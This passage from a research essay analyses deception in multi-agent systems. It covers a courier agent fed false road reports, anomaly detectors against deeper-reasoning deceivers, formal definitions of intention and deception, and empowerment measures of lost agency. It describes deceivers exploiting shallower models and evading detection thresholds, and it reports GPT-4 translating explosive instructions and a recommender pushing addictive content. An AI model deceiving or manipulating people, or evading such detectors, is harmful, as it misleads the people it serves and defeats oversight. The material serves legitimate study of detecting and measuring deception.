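In the tiger game, the agent also hears a creak when the other agent opens a door. It can combine this with its model of the other agent to judge whether the earlier growls still indicate where the tiger is.

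Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly change another's model, which rules out "mind control". An agent can influence another's beliefs only by changing something the other observes. This assumption holds for false messages, but not for an opponent who deletes the courier's ring road recipe. Their framework also has no intentions in Bratman's sense, since the agent computes the best action for each set of beliefs instead of committing to a plan.

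### Why a deeper opponent stays out of reach

The other agent's beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent, and so on without end, so a usable model has to stop at some level. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) calls this level an agent's depth of mentalising and numbers the levels from −1.

| Depth | How the agent treats others | In the courier example |
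|---|---|---|
| −1 | Reacts without modelling them | An opponent closes the bridge on most Mondays |
| 0 | Models them as depth −1 | The courier learns this habit and avoids the bridge on Mondays |
| 1 | Models them as depth 0 | An opponent leaves the bridge open for several Mondays so that the courier will come back, then closes it |
| 2 | Models them as depth 1 | The courier expects the trap |

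A depth-0 courier's list of possible opponent types includes only opponents who don't reason about the courier. A depth-1 opponent isn't on the list, because its next move depends on what the courier believes. More data does not help, because updating only redistributes probability among the types on the list. If the designer adds the missing type, the courier becomes a depth-2 agent, but its list still lacks a depth-3 opponent.

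No agent can avoid this by modeling every possible opponent. Suppose the courier had a program that correctly predicted which road any opponent would block. An opponent with a copy could use it to predict its own choice and then block the other road, making the prediction wrong. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this self-reference to the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A shallower agent may still guess correctly in a particular case, but it cannot be right in general.

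Modeling more levels also takes much more computation. If an agent considers M models at each level, planning at level l means solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models at each of three levels, the agent must solve about a thousand.

### Detecting a deceiver without understanding it

Alon and colleagues observe that a victim can notice that something is wrong without knowing what. They compare this to a parasite that gets into an ants' nest by looking like an ant but can still give itself away by eating instead of working.

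Their mechanism, named after the Hebrew letter aleph, runs alongside the agent's normal reasoning. In each round, it does the following:

1. It simulates many possible histories for each type of opponent the agent can model.
2. It checks whether the opponent's actual behaviour is typical of each type. If a type's actions don't depend on earlier rounds, comparing how often each action occurs is enough. Otherwise, the mechanism compresses the real and simulated histories with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and checks whether they shrink by similar amounts. Repetitive behaviour shrinks more than varied behaviour.
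3. It checks whether the agent's total reward so far lies within the range that each type would normally produce.
4. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check.
5. If no type is left, the agent stops using its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy that does not depend on them.

The reward check matters because a deceiver eventually has to profit. In many games, this leaves the victim with less than it expected.

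*AVCORP* (2026), a collection of annotated utterances for training detectors, argues that a deceiver reasons one level above its target, so a detector has to infer what the other player wants it to believe and why. Alon and colleagues' agent can't do this. It gets a warning but no information about the deceiver's aim, so its response has to be crude.

### Results in two games

Alon and colleagues first simulated a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. Otherwise, both get nothing.

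The depth-0 receiver models two kinds of sender. A bargainer starts low and offers more after a refusal, while a random sender makes random offers whether or not the receiver refuses. The receiver therefore benefits from refusing a bargainer but should accept whatever a random sender offers.

A depth-1 sender exploits this by opening with a fairly high offer. A bargainer would almost never do that, so the receiver correctly concludes that a random sender is much more likely. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender would be equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so the receiver finds a run of low offers no more suspicious than any other and keeps accepting. The sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's preferences.

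With the mechanism, the receiver refuses every further offer once it detects an anomaly. A sender that knows this has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn roughly what it would have earned from a random sender. In the main illustration, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

The defence works by deterrence. Any positive offer is worth more to the receiver than a refusal, and permanent refusal can't bring better offers later. If the sender doesn't know about the defence, triggering it only costs the receiver money. A designer who uses it should therefore tell opponents about it.

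The other game is zero-sum. One of two payoff tables is chosen at random, and only the row player knows which. Each number in the table is the amount the row player gains and the column player loses. Neither player sees these amounts until the end.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

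A naive row player, who expects the column player to choose each column equally often, plays top in game 1 and bottom in game 2. A depth-0 column player uses this to infer which game they are playing and picks the column worth 0. A depth-1 row player in game 1 therefore starts with the bottom row. The column player concludes that this is game 2, picks left and loses 4. On average, the two players' rewards differed by 7 points out of a possible 8.

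A depth-2 column player recognizes the trick and picks the right-hand column, so the row player loses 2. Alon and colleagues gave the mechanism to this row player. The row player then detected that the column player was not behaving like a depth-0 agent and switched to minimax, which in game 1 means playing the top row. The column player's best reply was then the middle column, and both received 0. The mechanism protected a deceiver from an opponent with greater depth, but this result does not show that the mechanism would have protected the original victim, the depth-0 column player.

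### False alarms and opponents who know the threshold

The parameter ω sets how strict the reward check is. In the published algorithm, a total passes if it lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals, so a higher ω is stricter, although parts of the paper's text describe the opposite effect. With ω at 0.05, a genuine random sender has about a 10 per cent chance of failing in the first round. The check runs every round, and a type that fails once is ruled out permanently. If the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 12 would be 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 per cent. Each total includes the earlier rounds, so the real figure is lower, but still above 10 per cent.

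A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so a receiver that starts refusing after round 3 because of a false alarm gives up about 4.5 units. In the simulations, receivers with strict settings lost much of their income from genuine random senders.

An alarm may also go off only because the agent's model was wrong, the opponent made a mistake, or the opponent is simpler than expected. Even unexpected generosity can trigger it. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a degree of confidence, which would allow a milder response. They also think an oversensitive detector of this kind could help explain paranoid thinking in people.

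The opposite problem is an opponent that stays just inside the limits. An agent that reasons more deeply can do this by simulating the mechanism and predicting when it will be triggered. In the ultimatum game, one type of deceptive sender kept pretending to be random, adapted its offers to the checks, and broke them only when obeying was no longer profitable. Some settings of the mechanism cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with the unprotected game. No setting was best against every sender, so the designer has to decide which opponents are most likely. The mechanism makes deception less profitable, but the victim is not always better off when the ratio between the two players' incomes falls.

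### Adding a detector to the BDI loop

This detector provides part of the self-monitoring that Swarup demands. The agent monitors its opponent's behaviour and its own rewards, but not its own reasoning. If an opponent has changed the agent's goals, the agent's rewards may match its new expectations, so the detector may miss the change. The detector also relies on the agent's simulations and records, which an opponent could damage.

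A BDI agent with such a detector needs a log of past messages and results, because its belief base normally holds only current beliefs. It also needs a model of how likely each type of source is to send a given message, and AgentSpeak does not provide probabilities. The agent has to run the check after it takes in events and before it drops goals it believes are impossible. Otherwise, it could drop a goal because of a lie it has not checked.

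Finally, the agent needs fallback plans that do not depend on the suspect source. In Jason, the courier could have these two:

```
+closed(Road)[source(S)] : on(Road) & not alarm(S)[source(self)]
    <- !change_route(Road).

+closed(Road)[source(S)] : on(Road) & alarm(S)[source(self)]
    <- !drive_on_and_look(Road).
```

The label `source(self)` means that only the courier's own detector can raise the alarm. Without it, an opponent could send the courier an alarm about the honest traffic office. The acceptance function should also refuse messages that add or delete plans, because an opponent could otherwise remove the fallback.

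Three false messages about the road the courier was using stopped it at 11:25. Suppose an honest source would report such a closure in one message out of ten, independently each time, and the detector raises the alarm when the probability of the series falls below 1 per cent. Two such messages have a probability of exactly 1 per cent and three have a probability of 0.1 per cent, so the third sets off the alarm at 11:25. With the detector, the courier drives on to look at the bridge and delivers the medicine at 11:50.

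An opponent who knew the threshold could stay below it, but this particular attack would then fail. If the opponent stopped after two messages, the courier would arrive at 11:50. With only the 11:05 message, it would arrive at noon, just in time.

A better-timed lie needs only one message. Suppose the courier hears at 11:12 that the bridge is closed. Going back for the ring road would get it to the clinic at 12:14, so it believes that delivery by noon is impossible and drops the goal. A single closure report is not unusual, so the detector doesn't flag it. The courier needs the stricter rule for abandoning a delivery, which would send it on to the bridge, three minutes away. It would then find the road open and reach the clinic at 11:30.

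## How to represent and measure damage to another's agency

The courier can use a detector to notice a suspicious series of messages and still deliver the medicine. But its model doesn't describe what the sender was trying to do to it, or how much it would have lost if the attack had worked. To represent both, a model has to include the attacker's aims as well as the victim's state. Bratman's work on acting together is a useful place to start.

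### Going to New York by force

Two people can do the same thing at the same time without doing it together. In his 1992 account of shared cooperative activity, Bratman argued that they may not be doing it together even if each intends that they both do it. In his example, two people each intend that they go to New York together, but one plans to force the other into the trunk of a car. Both will get to New York, but this is an abduction and not a joint trip.

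A kidnapper can intend that he and his victim take a trip together. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, calls this intending a joint activity in "the mafia sense". He excludes it by requiring the two people's intentions to interlock, meaning that each intends the activity to happen partly by way of the other's intention. The kidnapper doesn't intend this, because his plan would work just as well if the victim had no wish to go. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, uses the same condition to rule out a trip on which each traveller plans to throw the other into the trunk.

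Interlocking intentions still allow some kinds of interference. Suppose you intend to drive to New York, and I trick you into taking the train. I rely on your intention to get there but override your plan to drive. Bratman therefore also requires each person to intend that their detailed plans fit together. His other conditions include some willingness to help, responsiveness to what the other does, and common knowledge of all these conditions.

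These conditions distinguish cases that look the same in a model of stable intentions. Bratman imagines a stranger who walks beside you down Fifth Avenue and would like to thwart you. He would prefer to push you along, but he isn't strong enough, so he does the best he can given what you are doing. You do the same, and each of you knows what the other is up to. Your intentions are in equilibrium, as they might be with a friend, but unlike a friend, the stranger doesn't intend your walk to come about through your own intention.

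The stranger also fails Bratman's conditions without harming you, so they are not a test for damage. Bratman offers them as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether other arrangements would also suffice. Some victims may even meet the conditions. Bratman thinks one participant can coerce another into an activity they then really share, and in 2022 he also considers a shared intention that arises from serious deception. Suppose an opponent falsely tells the courier that the clinic has closed and suggests coffee. Both now intend to have coffee together, each by way of the other's intention, and their plans fit together. The conditions don't cover how people came to have their intentions.

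Bratman's account distinguishes a kidnapper from a travelling companion, but it doesn't represent what the kidnapped person has lost. Bratman meant it to explain cooperation, not to describe victims, so this omission is not a fault.

### What an attacker intends

A BDI program keeps its intentions in a store, but a designer modelling a real opponent usually can't look inside that store. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what the agent would do if it could get an outcome without acting for it. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that other action were certain to bring about the same outcome.

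In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the insurers were going to pay him anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The formal condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as under π],

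where U is the agent's utility, π is the policy it chose, π̂ is an alternative, and Y is the set of outcomes in question. Y must also be as small as possible, which keeps side effects out of it.

Suppose an opponent gains 10 if the courier is late and loses 1 by sending a false message that will make it late. Sending the message is worth 9, and silence is worth 0. If the courier were certain to be late anyway, silence would be worth 10, so the opponent intends the delay. The message also makes the courier waste fuel. If the courier were certain to waste the fuel but would be on time without the message, silence would still be worth 0, so the opponent doesn't intend the waste. The definition also counts the false belief as intended, even though it is only a means to the delay, because silence would be worth 10 if the courier were certain to believe the lie without hearing it.

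Ward and colleagues also give a test for intention that relies only on behaviour. An observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. If it does, it had intended that outcome. They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which researchers had trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin.

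They then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model, in a few short conversations. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana at the start, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple.

The test can go wrong because an observer who tries to fix one outcome can easily change something else too. In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues point out that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 notice what the text was about, in which case the teaching was unintentional. It may instead have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

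The behavioural test matches the agent's actual reasons only if the agent always responds optimally to such changes and switches policy only when it gains by switching. An opponent who knew about the test could defeat it by sending false messages even after the courier had given up.

Ward and colleagues note that BDI models usually treat intention as primitive and are hard to combine with statistical learning. Their own causal definition explains why an agent acted, which a stored intention does not. But it covers only a single choice of policy, not how an intention filters later options or why an agent is reluctant to reconsider it. A designer can use stored intentions to build the courier and the causal definition to judge what its opponent intends.

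### When a false belief counts as deception

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, had earlier used a similar idea of intention to define deception. They say an agent believes something if it acts as though it knew it to be true and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. A sender then deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

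1. The sender intends to bring about the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The sender does not believe it.

The table applies this to four ways in which the courier might receive the report "the bridge is closed" and turn back.

| Sender | Intends the courier to turn back | Courier has a false belief | Sender doesn't believe the report | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
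| An opponent who knows the bridge is open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The traffic office, when the bridge really is closed | Yes | No | No | No |
| The traffic office, misled by a faulty sensor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The traffic office, which said "open" over a radio that garbled the message | No | Yes | Yes | No |

This lets a designer distinguish a forged report from an honest one in the specification. It doesn't help the courier, whose record is the same in all four cases.

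The definition of belief is broad, as the main example shows. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It can stand its ground or retreat. It gains 2 if the attacker doesn't attack, and 1 for standing if strong or retreating if weak. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. In one equilibrium, the defender always stands its ground, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender then gets 2 by bluffing, compared with 1 by retreating.

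The attacker never attacks, so it acts as though the defender were strong, and it would have attacked if it had known the defender was weak. Under the definition, a weak defender has therefore deceived it. But the attacker may know that one defender in ten is weak and sensibly bet that this one is strong. In that case, the bluff has hidden information from the attacker without changing its estimate. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no notion of belief may be less precise than a continuous one.

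Deception also requires a false belief, so an opponent who describes the café's cakes truthfully until the courier no longer cares about the clinic has not deceived the courier. Even where the definition applies, it does not measure how much damage the deception did.

### Counting the courier's options

Swarup wants a theory that can measure such damage, and he mentions empowerment as a promising candidate. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment measures this kind of preparedness as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations. In Klyubin's version, as *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* presents it, this is

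empowerment = max I(A; O),

where A is a sequence of actions and O is what the agent observes right after it. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices. I(A; O) is the mutual information, which equals H(O) − H(O | A). H(O) is the uncertainty about the observation in bits, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known.

Suppose the courier is at a crossroads and has to take one of four open roads. They lead to the clinic, the depot, a café and a garage, and the courier can recognise each place when it arrives. If it chose each road equally often, the uncertainty about where it would end up would be

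H(O) = −4 × ¼ log₂ ¼ = 2 bits.

Once the courier's choice is known, no uncertainty about the outcome remains, so H(O | A) is 0. No other distribution of choices gives higher mutual information, so the courier's empowerment is 2 bits. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) gives the general rule that if actions fully determine the outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. If an opponent closes two of the roads, the courier can reach two places, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If only one road is left, its empowerment is 0.

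An agent that can reach many places still has no empowerment if it can't control which one it reaches. Suppose the opponent diverts traffic at random, so that every road leads to each of the four places a quarter of the time. The courier may still end up at any of them, but H(O) and H(O | A) are both 2 bits, so its empowerment is 0.

To measure one opponent's contribution to the damage, a designer must compare the agent's empowerment with what it would have been without that opponent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) treats a drop in a person's empowerment as reduced agency and measures the drop against a counterfactual. The paper deals with AI assistants that help one person but leave a bystander able to reach fewer states. Suppose a storm closes the courier's garage road and an opponent closes the clinic road, leaving two of four roads open. The courier has lost 1 bit since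 the morning. Without the opponent it would have had three roads and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so the opponent is responsible for 0.58 bits of the loss.

The designer's model must also include how the opponent reacts. If the opponent waits until the courier has chosen a road and then always turns the courier back to the crossroads, all four roads are open at the start, but every choice has the same result. The courier's empowerment is 2 bits if the model contains only the roads, and 0 if it also contains the opponent's policy. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

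### Why attack 3 leaves the figure unchanged

In attack 3, which steers the agent's desires, the opponent leaves the roads alone and talks the courier into wanting to sit in the café. The courier can still reach four places that it can tell apart, so its empowerment remains 2 bits. The formula doesn't include goals, which Salge and colleagues regard as a strength because they can compare agents without knowing their goals. They also stress that empowerment measures what an agent could do, not what it does, so it stays the same under an attack on goals, which changes only what the agent does.

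*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from how the world actually works, from subjective empowerment, based on how the agent thinks it works. The table gives both, in bits, for the courier at the crossroads, whose original goal is the clinic.

| Attack | What the opponent does | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Closes two roads | 1 | 1, once the courier knows |
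| 2 | Deletes the recipe for reaching the clinic | 2, or 1.58 if only stored recipes count as actions | The same |
| 3 | Makes the courier prefer the café | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Falsely reports that the clinic road is closed | 2 | 1.58 |
| 5 | Makes the café and the garage impossible to tell apart | 1.58 | 2, if the courier doesn't notice |
| 6 | Puts a ruinous toll on every road | 2 | 2 |

The gap between the two figures reveals attack 4, but only someone who knows the real state of the roads can calculate that gap. Neither figure reveals attack 3 or attack 6, and four ruinous options count as much as four good ones.

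*Active Inference* also describes "actual" empowerment, which shrinks once an agent has preferences, because the agent then considers a narrower range of actions. This measure does not help either, because a courier set on the clinic and a courier that an opponent has set on the café each always take the same road, so both have an actual empowerment of 0. By this measure, every firm intention looks like a loss, whereas Bratman sees such intentions as part of what makes an agent effective.

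### Measures that include goals

An opponent can raise the courier's empowerment while doing harm. Suppose the opponent closes the roads to the clinic and the depot but gives the courier a radio with 16 stations. The courier can now produce 2 × 16 = 32 distinguishable outcomes, or 5 bits of empowerment, but can't deliver the medicine. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this can happen without limit, and that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment may prefer to give them influence over things irrelevant to all their goals.

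They compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham called individual power. For each goal a person might have, it takes the probability C that they would achieve the goal if they pursued it. It then combines these as

power = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all the goals),

where a higher ζ gives more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. If the courier's possible goals are to reach each of the four places, its power is log₂ 4 = 2 with all roads open and 1 with two closed. The radio adds nothing.

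Individual power also falls under some deceptions that leave empowerment unchanged. Suppose the opponent rearranges the signposts so that every sign is wrong, and the courier follows them. The four roads still lead to four places, so the courier's empowerment is 2 bits. But the courier would fail at any goal it pursued, so every C is 0 and its individual power falls to minus infinity.

Attack 3 still leaves individual power at 2. The measure includes every goal the courier might have, regardless of its actual goal, so changing the actual goal doesn't affect the result.

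Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from the path they take. It can never exceed empowerment. They assume that the goal stays fixed during the interaction, but a designer could adapt the idea by using the goal each agent had before the attack. For example, there might be many couriers, with a quarter of them bound for each of four places. If they are left alone, each goes where it meant to go, and an observer learns 2 bits about its original goal from its path. If the opponent talks them all into going to the café, the observer learns 0 bits.

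This adapted measure responds to some forms of attack 3 but not others. If the opponent persuaded the clinic-bound couriers to go to the café and the café-bound couriers to go to the clinic, and swapped the other two groups in the same way, an observer could still work out every courier's original goal. The measure would still be 2 bits, although no courier did what it had set out to do. The designer should therefore also report the share of couriers who achieve their original goals. That share falls from 100 per cent to 25 per cent when all the couriers go to the café, and to 0 after the swap. Both measures need data from many couriers or many runs, so neither can show what one courier lost on one morning.

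The choice of measure matters. In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment, individual power and goal revelation were correlated, but identified the same state as best only about half the time. They do not claim that any of the three is a safe objective for an AI system.

### Whose goal is it?

Comparing outcomes with original goals can make a legitimate change of goal look like damage. Suppose the clinic cancels its order, the depot manager truthfully tells the courier, and the courier goes to the café. The courier has abandoned its original goal, just as it would have done after attack 3. To distinguish the manager's influence from the opponent's, a designer needs a view of how an agent should acquire its goals.

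Swarup draws on two accounts that cover damage to agency more fully than the BDI model does. One is the relational account of the sociologists Emirbayer and Mische, in which agency consists of reusing past patterns of thought and action, imagining possible futures, and judging between them in practice. Reusing past patterns resembles a plan library, and imagining futures resembles planning. Attack 3 affects judgement, since the courier still knows the way to the clinic and can imagine going there. But in this account people form their judgements through their dealings with others, so outside influence is a normal part of agency and can't by itself count as damage. Swarup notes that the theory does not deal specifically with adversaries and that nobody has yet put it in mathematical form.

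The enactive account, which grew out of work on how organisms interact with their surroundings, sets three requirements for being an agent. An agent must be able to distinguish itself from its surroundings, be able to initiate actions, and act according to its own goals and norms. A person locked in a car trunk can't start or stop the trip. The courier in the café walked there by itself and is doing what it wants, so it seems to meet all three requirements. One could argue that the courier's goal isn't its own by extending the line between self and surroundings to cover goals. But Swarup describes enactive work as concentrating on sensing and movement and on the minimum that makes something an agent, which the manipulated courier far exceeds.

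Of these approaches, only empowerment gives a number, but it leaves out the goals that the relational and enactive accounts include. Swarup hopes to combine the approaches but warns that related information-theoretic methods are hard to apply beyond the simplest agents and environments.

A partial solution is to compare the real victim with a hypothetical one. Ward and colleagues (the 2024 paper) describe a recommender system that earns a reward of 1 whenever a user watches something. The user will watch anything in their preferred genre, either comedy or drama, but will also watch addictive content. The system can match the user's taste or always show addictive content, and both policies succeed every time. It intends the same outcome in both cases, so its intention does not distinguish help from manipulation. If the user were someone whom addictive content doesn't tempt, matching their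 taste would still succeed every time, but showing addictive content never would. Ward and colleagues use this hypothetical user only to illustrate how to change a causal model, but a designer can use the same comparison to test for manipulation.

The hypothetical courier would change its plans only in response to true information that bears on what it already wanted. Like the real courier, it would give up the delivery after the manager's news that the order was cancelled. But it would ignore the opponent's talk of cakes and drive to the clinic, so the real courier's visit to the café would count as damage. The result depends on what the designer allows the hypothetical courier to respond to. Under the rule used here, a friend who taught the courier to enjoy coffee would also count as an attacker, unless the designer allowed agents to acquire new tastes from their friends.
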